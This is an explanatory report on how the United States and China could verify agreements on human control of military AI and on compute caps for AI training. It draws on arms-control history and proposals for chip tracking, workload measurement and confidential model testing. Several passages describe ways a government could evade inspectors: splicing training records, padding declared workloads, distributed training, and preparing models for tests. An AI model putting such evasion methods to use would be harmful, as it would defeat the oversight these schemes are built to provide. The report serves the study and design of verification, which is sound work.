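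| Kind of agreement | Why a government would keep it | What the other side depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Declaratory commitment | It gave its word in public, and breaking it could be embarrassing | The government's honesty |
| Agreement that relies on a third party | An outside body inspects it | The outside body's competence and neutrality |
| Verified agreement | The other side would find out and respond | Its own evidence and its own ability to respond |
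| Self-enforcing agreement | Breaking it would hurt the government that broke it, even if nobody noticed | A correct reading of that government's interests |

A third party can be honest and still miss a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s and found nothing wrong at the sites Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex they had been inspecting. Iraq's neighbours had relied on the agency, but it had no practical way to inspect those buildings. The United States and China would also struggle to find a third party that did not depend on either of them for money or access.

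Self-enforcing agreements take the least work to maintain because nobody has to inspect anything. Pilots from hostile countries, for example, follow the same altitude rules because a pilot who ignored them might hit another aircraft. But a limit on AI is self-enforcing only if governments would not want to break it even if they expected to get away with it. How far that is true depends on each side's incentives to race, and a government's interests can change without the other side noticing.

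### Detecting a violation before it pays off

A verified agreement is trustless only if each side can detect the violations that matter. Detection and response together must also take less time than a violator needs, after the first breach, to gain a decisive advantage (the breakout time). And inspection must not expose so much that the inspected side would prefer no agreement.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how negotiators use breakout time. American officials estimated that Iran could have produced enough material for one bomb in two or three months. They designed the limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks to lengthen that time to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and act.

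The response to a violation is easy to neglect. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé argued that a violator cares less about being found out than about what happens next. The injured government may have only ambiguous evidence, and its own public may prefer to explain it away. Treaty drafters can help a little. Baker and colleagues note that a cheating state might turn inspectors away, and that an agreement can define such a refusal as a violation in itself, so the other side doesn't have to prove what the state was hiding.

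How good detection has to be depends on what a government could gain or lose by cheating. Let *G* be its gain if nobody catches it, *L* its loss if the other side catches it in time, and *p* the probability of being caught in time. Cheating brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, compared with 0 for keeping the agreement, so it leaves the government worse off on average when *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

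If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the threshold probability of detection is 10/50, or 0.2. At that probability, the expected gain of 0.8 × 10 cancels the expected loss of 0.2 × 40. At 0.3, a cheater loses 5 units on average. An inspectorate that misses most violations can therefore still deter them, provided the penalty is much larger than the gain from cheating.

With AI the prize could be very large. If a government thought a secretly trained system would give it a lasting military advantage worth 360 units, and *L* were still 40, the threshold would be 0.9. Weak penalties also raise the threshold. If the violator expected only a diplomatic protest, and to lose 10 units from it, the threshold would rise to 0.5 even with the original prize of 10.

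Breakout time also affects whether cheating is worthwhile. Suppose that each month of cheating carries a 10 per cent chance of discovery and that the other side needs two months to respond. If the breakout time is four months, only discovery in the first two months leaves enough time to respond, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. This is just below the threshold of 0.2, so cheating is worthwhile. If the breakout time is five months, discovery in any of the first three months is early enough. The chance rises to about 0.27, and cheating is no longer worthwhile, even though the monthly chance of discovery is the same.

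These calculations assume a rival that weighs the risks and benefits of cheating. If the detection probability *p* is 0.25, a government that cheats anyway, because it is reckless or overestimates its ability to hide, will go undetected three times in four. A state that wants to rely on an agreement whatever it thinks of the other side needs a detection probability well above the level that would deter a careful rival.

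### When inspection is itself a danger

More inspection would raise *p*, but governments often refuse it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They ask why states run expensive arms races when both sides could save the money by agreeing to stop, a puzzle much like Fearon's about war. In their view, the main obstacle is monitoring. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to prove that it is complying, but the same information may help its rival find the weapons, copy them, or discover how weak the state is. If the rival needs more openness than the state can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even when both would keep it.

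In a hypothetical case, inspectors who visit a share *s* of a country's secret sites have a detection probability of *s*/2, so they must visit 40 per cent of the sites to reach the threshold of 0.2. If the country believes a rival that had seen more than 30 per cent of them could plan a disarming strike, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If an instrument doubled what inspectors learn about compliance at each site, they would need to visit only 20 per cent, and an agreement would become possible.

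One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. UN inspectors wanted access to sites belonging to the security services to check that Iraq was not hiding banned weapons there. The same access could have helped the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein, and he had some reason to fear this. American and British aircraft bombed buildings of his security services in December 1998, and American newspapers reported soon afterwards that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it endured years of sanctions, partly because it would not be open enough to prove this.

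The Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1955, when President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. Khrushchev rejected the idea as espionage. Accepting it would also have been embarrassing, because the Soviet bomber force was much smaller than Washington feared, as American spy flights soon showed.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which compares technologies that have both civilian and military uses. When outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses, they need more intrusive inspections. When a technology is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, each inspection exposes more. AI seems to have both problems. The same model can help a shipping company plan routes and an army supply its troops, and inspecting it closely could reveal both trade and military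 secrets.

### What three arms treaties could check

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements, known as SALT I. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither side allowed inspectors in. Each checked the other with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, called national technical means, and both promised not to interfere with these or hide their launchers from them. The text didn't state how many land-based launchers the Soviet Union had, and the Americans relied on their own estimate of 1,618.

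SALT I came close to being trustless because its limits matched what satellites could see. A missile silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig, so a satellite was likely to pass over it before it was finished. Satellites had also largely removed Coe and Vaynman's obstacle for silos. Each side already knew where the other's silos were, so a government gave away little by agreeing not to hide them. But satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew throughout the 1970s despite the limit on launchers. Negotiators on AI could make the same mistake by limiting whatever is easiest to count.

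The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, while inspectors from the other side watched. A total ban made checking easier because a single missile was proof of a violation, so inspectors did not have to keep count.

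Inspectors could also visit former missile bases at short notice. Some lived for years outside a missile factory in the other country, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and their counterparts at Magna in Utah. The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans checked what left the plant but didn't enter the workshops. This was a practical answer to the transparency problem, because the inspectors learned what they needed about the banned missile and relatively little about the rest of the factory.

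Even so, the Americans also disliked being inspected. During the talks they demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere at any time. They dropped the demand when the Soviets showed they were willing to agree, because American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their facilities. At the signing, President Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied that Reagan repeated it at every meeting.

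The treaty's end supports Iklé's argument. The on-site inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. American intelligence had detected the violation, but five years of complaints didn't reverse it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in April 1972, a few weeks before SALT I, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government was one of the convention's three depositaries, yet it expanded its secret weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes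 that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

In the calculation above, both *p* and *L* were close to zero, so a government that saw any value in the weapons had little reason to stop. The promise also did not reassure others about the country that kept it. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet one, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were still secretly making such weapons.

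Governments tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its biological defence work. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and checking an AI agreement is more like inspecting such laboratories than inspecting missile silos.

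### The promises of Lima and Shenzhen

The United States and China have reportedly made two promises so far about human control of military AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that in Lima in November 2024, the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reports the same promise and adds that humans should have this control "instead of AI". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

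Both governments put the Lima promise in writing, but neither published a way to check it, so it is a declaratory commitment. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software used to determine whether an attack is under way, so a leader might be fully in control of the decision and still act on a software error.

The Lima promise may be partly self-enforcing, since few leaders would want to give up personal control of their most destructive weapons. But that interest has limits. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s they deployed a system called Perimeter to ensure it. David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Perimeter's designers considered a fully automatic version but rejected it, leaving the last decision to a few officers in a bunker.

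Far less is on record about the Shenzhen promise of 19 November 2026, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

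These versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks its own target, while a rule about launching major operations might not. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The administration seems very unlikely to intend the broadest version to apply to this command.

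Bessent is well placed to know about the agreement, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, calls him the lead American official on relations with China. But he is a treasury secretary describing a military rule in a television interview, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump was vaguer, telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The White House did not respond when Frudd's newspaper asked for more about the agreement.

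Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes only Xi's familiar call for AI to stay under human control and does not mention military decisions. Stan (2026) had already reported that call in September, in *‘Always under human control’*. China's embassy in Washington used almost the same words on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. These statements do not confirm what Bessent said, and no Chinese official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied it.

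The Shenzhen promise is thus weaker than the Lima one, even as a declaratory commitment. China might well agree with all of Bessent's versions, but nobody can hold it to words it hasn't published. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would still have to settle which actions are "major" and how much a human must do to count as involved.

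Countries are also less likely to keep the agreement out of self-interest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its opponents. An army that is losing because its officers are slower than the enemy's software will be tempted to remove them from the process.

### Why software in a command system is hard to inspect

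To verify either promise, an inspector would have to find out whether a human really decides. Satellites can't show this, because a missile launched on a general's order looks the same as one launched by a program.

Suppose China let American inspectors into a command post, and they found a program that asks an officer to approve every strike. An administrator might be able to remove that step by changing one setting, and could send the change to every other command post within minutes of the inspectors' departure. The inspectors could compare the program's hash with that of an approved copy, but a match would show only that the files were identical on the machines they could reach, at that moment. The breakout time for a rule about software could therefore be minutes, whereas a government that wanted its missiles back after the INF Treaty would have had to rebuild them, which would have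 taken a long time and many workers.

Inspectors might not learn much from the files anyway. A modern AI model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read line by line as engineers read an ordinary program. Inspectors could test the model on sample situations, though its owners might have prepared it for the tests.

Human approval can also become a formality. An officer who has half a minute to approve 40 targets is technically involved in the decision, but has less than a second to consider each one. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could start relying on the machine's recommendations. An inspector who visited in peacetime could miss this problem, because the same officer would be working without time pressure.

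Access may be the greatest difficulty. An American inspector who understood how China's command network passes on orders would also know where to attack it, and a Chinese inspector would learn the same about the American network. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is probably at its worst here, because inspectors would need to examine the system each side most needs to protect. The two militaries could still explain their approval procedures to each other or invite observers to an exercise. These would be useful confidence-building measures, but they wouldn't show what either side's software would do in a war.

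### Where the trust goes

No agreement is literally trustless. Bitcoin's users have to trust that its software works as they think and that no single group controls most of the network's computing power. An American president who relied on SALT I had to trust the satellites and the analysts who interpreted the photographs.

The computer pioneer Ken Thompson showed in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that reading a program's code cannot rule out a back door. Programmers use a compiler to turn the code they write into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to any login program it processes and copies this trick into any new compiler it builds. A programmer could study every line of the original code for the login program and the new compiler and find nothing wrong. An inspector who checks a rival's software is therefore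 also relying on the tools that built it and the tools used to check it.

In a trustless agreement, each government trusts instruments and procedures that both sides can examine with their own experts, instead of trusting its rival. This matters because a government can take a measuring device apart but can't examine a rival leader's intentions. The hotline's keying tapes worked on the same principle.

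The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such an instrument from 1996 to 2002. They wanted to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon part inside. Their device measured the radiation, compared it with agreed values behind a barrier, and showed the inspector only a green or a red light. The owner of the plutonium feared that the device would leak secrets, while the inspector feared that the owner had rigged it to show green.

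Choosing a device at random can ease the inspector's worry. Suppose the owner supplies ten identical devices. The inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the owner has rigged two or more, at least one is among the nine. If the owner has rigged only one, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is the one in use and a 90 per cent chance that the inspector finds it, far above the threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example. The owner is safe too, because the nine devices that leave the country have never been near the plutonium. The method still assumes that the inspector's engineers would recognise a rigged device, which Thompson's compiler gives some reason to doubt.

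Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI, including devices that both sides would vet and then attach to AI chips to check what a data centre is doing. They also recommend combining several largely independent kinds of evidence, so that an agreement doesn't depend on any single instrument. Many of these technologies are still at the design stage, and engineers don't yet know how well they would work against a government determined to fool them.

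## How each side could check the other's chips, data centres and models

Two governments making a trustless agreement on AI would have to make promises that can be checked against evidence. They could cap the compute used to train any single model, pause the training of new models, set rules for how companies run finished models, or require safety tests before release. Inspectors would need to see different things for each.

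| Promise | What inspectors must establish | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | How many operations each training run used | Being sure that nobody is training elsewhere |
| Pause | That chips are off or only running existing models | Telling training from ordinary use |
| Rules on deployment | Which model is running, for whom and with what safeguards | Finding every copy |
| Safety tests | That the tested model is the one in use and the results are genuine | Knowing whether the tests measure the danger |

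A pause is probably the simplest agreement to check. Inspectors would need to find only one large training run to prove a violation, just as one banned missile would have proved a violation of the INF Treaty. If inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre's chips were doing, the two governments could agree to switch the chips off. Inspectors could then check the data centre's power use, since an idle data centre draws very little.

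Inspectors would have to do much more to check rules on deployment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors would have to know about and monitor every running copy of a model. They suggest guarding a data centre so closely that nobody can take the model's weights out, and monitoring what happens inside. They are also cautious about safety tests, because the science of testing models is still young. Inspectors could confirm that they had tested the right model and still learn little about how dangerous it was.

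Baker and colleagues break all these promises down into the same four claims for inspectors to confirm: that a developer's declared work took place as described, that it kept to the rules, that the declared data centres did no other work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the weakest. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching a sensible cheat would be about 20 per cent.

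### What a cap means in chips and days

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an early treaty text that would ban any AI system trained above an agreed amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with three numerical limits on training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published the proposal in November 2025.

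Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, one chip would take 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds to perform 10²⁴ operations, or about 28,900 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). The table applies the same rate to all three limits.

| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement | Chip-days | On 1,000 chips | On 16 chips |
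|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve anything larger | 289 | 7 hours | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may train an existing model further with more than this | 2,890 | 3 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more than this | 28,900 | 29 days | 5 years |

The last column matters because the draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues say 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, not five, because they assume a less precise number format that lets each chip do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Anyone cheating would presumably choose the faster format, so negotiators should plan on two years.

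Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. At that price, 1,000 would cost about 31 million dollars, which is very little for a government, and could exceed the proposed cap within a month. But this would not give the cheating government a decisive advantage. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. A secret run just over the cap would produce a model weaker than many existing ones, unless the government had much better methods. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same 1,000 chips almost eight years.

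A low cap therefore gives other governments more warning, because a government that cheated would exceed it long before gaining much advantage. It is also harder to police, because much smaller violations have to be detected.

### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors could start at the factories because few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow new chips from production to installation. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips.

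Inspectors could check a random sample of chips on each visit instead of all of them. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. The company couldn't just say it had thrown the missing chips away, because the draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. But 1,000 chips could break the cap in only 29 days, so inspectors would have to come much more often than every 90 days.

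Scher and Thiergart think inspections of this kind could begin immediately. Later, the chips themselves could help verify their location. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip takes four thousandths of a second or less, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another machine could then reply in the chip's place.

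Chips that companies bought before the agreement are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and inspectors who watched only the factories would miss all of them. China also has a growing chip industry, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Governments already use satellites and other intelligence to search for each other's large data centres. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power demand, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The cluster that could break their cap in a month is therefore of a size that they aren't sure anyone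 would find.

This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. A government could put a data centre underground or under the sea, but it would need specialised contractors, whose staff could reveal the site.

The draft would let a government request a challenge inspection of any site it suspected. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and the other side could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

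Under these rules, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. An inspection needs the consent of an executive council, which decides by consensus and has the two countries as its first members. A veto would arouse suspicion, but it wouldn't obviously break the agreement. This seems to be the draft's most serious gap. Negotiators could close it by giving each side a fixed number of inspections that the other can't veto, as the INF Treaty did for former missile bases.

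### Measuring what a declared site computes

A declared data centre can still do undeclared work. Compute accounting compares the work a site's chips did with the amount its verified declarations explain. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can supply 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 280,000, the remaining 20,000 are too few for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs 28,900. If they find the same gap the next month, the total is 40,000 chip-days, which is enough.

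Small errors therefore add up. To rule out one such run in a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's 3.65 million chip-days. At a site with 100,000 chips, the share would be more than 99.9 per cent.

Sensors are unlikely to measure precisely how much work a chip is doing. A chip may do anything from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of the work it is theoretically capable of, and a power meter doesn't directly show how much. Inspectors would instead look for jobs that took longer or used more power than they should have. An operator could try to fool them by padding a declared program with useless instructions, so inspectors would also need to check the program's code.

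Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. In three months, 3,000 chips perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the cap in MIRI's draft, so that cap is too low for these methods to enforce with much confidence. The methods would suit a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP much better, because a site with 10,000 chips would have to hide almost 80 per cent of a year's work to exceed it.

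In 2026 researchers began to test how much electrical measurements reveal about what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings cover training, the running of finished models and work unrelated to AI. Some include training hidden within work declared as serving users, which is the deception an inspector would most need to detect. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also describes an attempt to identify a chip's work from the physical traces it leaves. This is much easier with a single chip on a test bench than in a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive inspectors.

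Inspectors could also use network taps to copy a sample of the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. The strongest version of this check would need new hardware, because manufacturers build some of the connections into the same package as the chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler approach, monitoring the link between the data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would hash and timestamp everything that passed in or out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched those hashes. Hidden work is of little use to an operator who can't send in instructions or get results out. Someone could still carry results out on a disk, so the building would also need guards. The method also doesn't show whether the declared work was allowed.

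Another option is to make large-scale training impractical by limiting the speed of the links between chips. When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. A link of 10 megabits a second, slower than many home connections, would take about 44 hours to carry that. The same link could carry more than 100,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for answering users' questions.

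Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. This would stop thousands of chips from training a model together. But 128 chips could still train one on their own, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days, so a slow link also works better for a high cap than a low one.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors could check that a declared training run took place by repeating parts of it. The developer would save snapshots of the model's weights throughout the run and declare the data and code used. The inspectors would then pick pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random, repeat the training from the earlier snapshot in each pair, and see whether they arrived at the later one.

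Suppose the developer divides a run of 10²⁴ FLOP into 1,000 stretches and inspectors repeat 30 of them. The repeats take 3 per cent of the original computing, or about nine days on 100 chips. If a tenth of the stretches were false, the inspectors would have about a 96 per cent chance of repeating at least one false stretch.

Recalculating honest work won't always give exactly the same result, because chips round off numbers and the order in which they add them can change the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to handle this for companies that pay someone else to train or run a model. The customer recalculates selected blocks of work on secure hardware, checks hashes to make sure nobody has altered the records, and accepts small numerical differences. A government is a more dangerous opponent than a cloud company, because it could spend years looking for ways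 to hide a false result within the permitted difference.

Forged training records are harder to detect. A cheat could join genuine stretches from two training runs and present them as one run. Only the stretch at the join would be false, and inspectors who repeated 30 of 1,000 stretches would have a 3 per cent chance of picking it. Baker and colleagues therefore also want quick tests on every stretch. For example, a model usually memorises the data it was trained on most recently, so inspectors can check whether each snapshot has memorised the data the record lists just before it. They can also require the developer to use the data in a random order, which makes a false record hard to prepare in advance. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments.

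### Checking a model without taking it

A developer won't hand its model's weights to a rival's inspectors, so the inspectors need a way to test the model without being able to copy the weights.

Some recent AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties combine secret data without showing it to each other. Suppose a Chinese developer has a model and American inspectors have a secret set of test questions. Both sides first read and approve a program that puts the questions to the model and reports only whether it passed. The developer then sends in the model's weights and the inspectors send in their questions, both encrypted. The chip confirms that it is running the approved program before it decrypts anything, and it signs the result. Inspectors could also confirm that they had tested the right model by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of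 the weights in everyday use. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

The pilot involved willing partners. A hostile government would be a much harder test, because it would have the chip in its own building and could take as long as it liked to break in. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and researchers found 55 weaknesses in similar technology from Intel and its competitor AMD in 2024 alone. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip has been made. If a flaw affected four million chips that cost $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion.

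Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this risk, because a government can replace a faulty device and keep the chip. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip takes snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. A protective case destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Some versions could also switch off chips used to break the rules. This would make the agreement easier to enforce, but a government might reasonably fear that a rival would switch off its data centres in a crisis. One remedy is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

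The third possibility is a jointly controlled facility. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the developer's guards would control the building and everything that left it. Metal shielding would block radio signals. If each test produced only a pass or a fail, it would release one bit of information. A model with 100 billion two-byte weights contains 1.6 trillion bits, so even if the inspectors rigged 1,000 tests to leak as much as possible, they would get only 1,000 bits, less than a billionth of the model.

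A jointly controlled facility seems the most promising of the three for rivals, because each side guards what it cares about. Supplying it with chips is still a problem, because repeating a training run closely may require the same type of chip that the developer used, and American inspectors may not trust a chip made by China's Huawei.

### People who might talk

Large AI projects need many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95 per cent. If only 30 people knew, it would fall to 26 per cent.

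The people involved wouldn't really be independent, since a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read part of what their employer has declared, so they would know if it was false. Employees would also meet inspectors in person regularly, which would make it harder for an employer to cut employees off. A programme could offer rewards and accept anonymous reports.

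MIRI's draft would void any contract that forbade whistleblowing and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But asylum would do little for an engineer whose relatives can't leave the country. Either government could also call the project a military secret and prosecute the engineer as a spy. The draft would make such a prosecution a violation, but the engineer might already be in prison by the time anyone enforced it.

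Inspectors could also interview staff, whose contradictory answers might reveal a secret project. Intelligence services would keep looking for informants and intercepting messages, as they already do. These methods also protect the technical checks, because a government that wanted to tamper with sensors or chips would need people to do it. They will weaken if AI systems take over the work, since a project with fewer staff has fewer potential informants.

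### What could outrun the limits

A fixed cap on training compute would gradually become less effective as training methods improved, even if inspectors could measure everything perfectly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could match with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen unmonitored chips could perform that much computation in 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about seven times more efficient on its own.

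The draft responds by banning research into more efficient training and better AI chips. This ban is drastic and harder to check than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. According to the draft's commentary, a few people with ordinary computers could still work on a new approach without anyone noticing. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute can last indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against them. This aim is more modest than MIRI's but fits better with what inspectors could measure.

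Distributed training lets chips in different places work on one model. A government could, for instance, divide 1,008 chips into 63 groups of 16. The draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, so this would violate its terms, but inspectors would have to find 63 small rooms instead of one building. The draft also limits the memory in each group to make it harder to train a large model this way.

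Developers are learning to train models over slower connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of machines trained a model well while communicating 500 times less than usual. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds and each exchange is 200 gigabytes. Exchanging after every step needs a link of 160 gigabits a second, but exchanging after every 500 steps needs only 0.32 gigabits a second, which an ordinary office connection can provide. A limit of 10 megabits a second would still prevent this, though by a much smaller margin. Chip tracking would also still work, unless developers learned to train strong models on thousands of home computers, in which case inspectors would depend mainly on informants.

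Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, poses different problems for inspectors. Because the model produces its own training data, inspectors can't require a random data order in advance, and they lose one of their best defences against forged records. Much of the computing also goes into producing answers, so the training may look like ordinary use from outside. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training and applies the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP to models that existed before the agreement. Whether that is low enough depends on how much ability developers can add with each operation, which keeps changing.

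The last problem is heavy use of models that already exist. A cap on training doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model a company may run, or stop it from setting thousands of them to work on AI research. Scher and colleagues considered this manageable because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up such research much. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then, so the argument is weaker now. To enforce limits on use, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, which is much more intrusive than checking that nobody was training a new one.

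### How close the tools are to working

Baker and colleagues sort the main tools into six layers, each of which could in principle check compliance with an agreement on its own. The table adds estimates from the two MIRI reports.

| Layer | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Simple versions are common; versions that resist a state may take two to five years | The owner can attack the chip, and flaws may be permanent |
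| Network taps and similar devices | Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips | The strongest taps need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Important technical problems remain unsolved | Too imprecise for small violations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start with little preparation | A government can pick loyal staff |
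| Interviews | Could start with little preparation | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The figure of two to five years comes from a 2024 study. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the year after it and thought it would still take the full two to five years.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think that many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon. Inspectors who can walk around a data centre, count its chips and install cameras can do without much of the missing technology, and so without most of the methods the two studied, which they say need years of research. The technology still matters because governments may refuse that much access.

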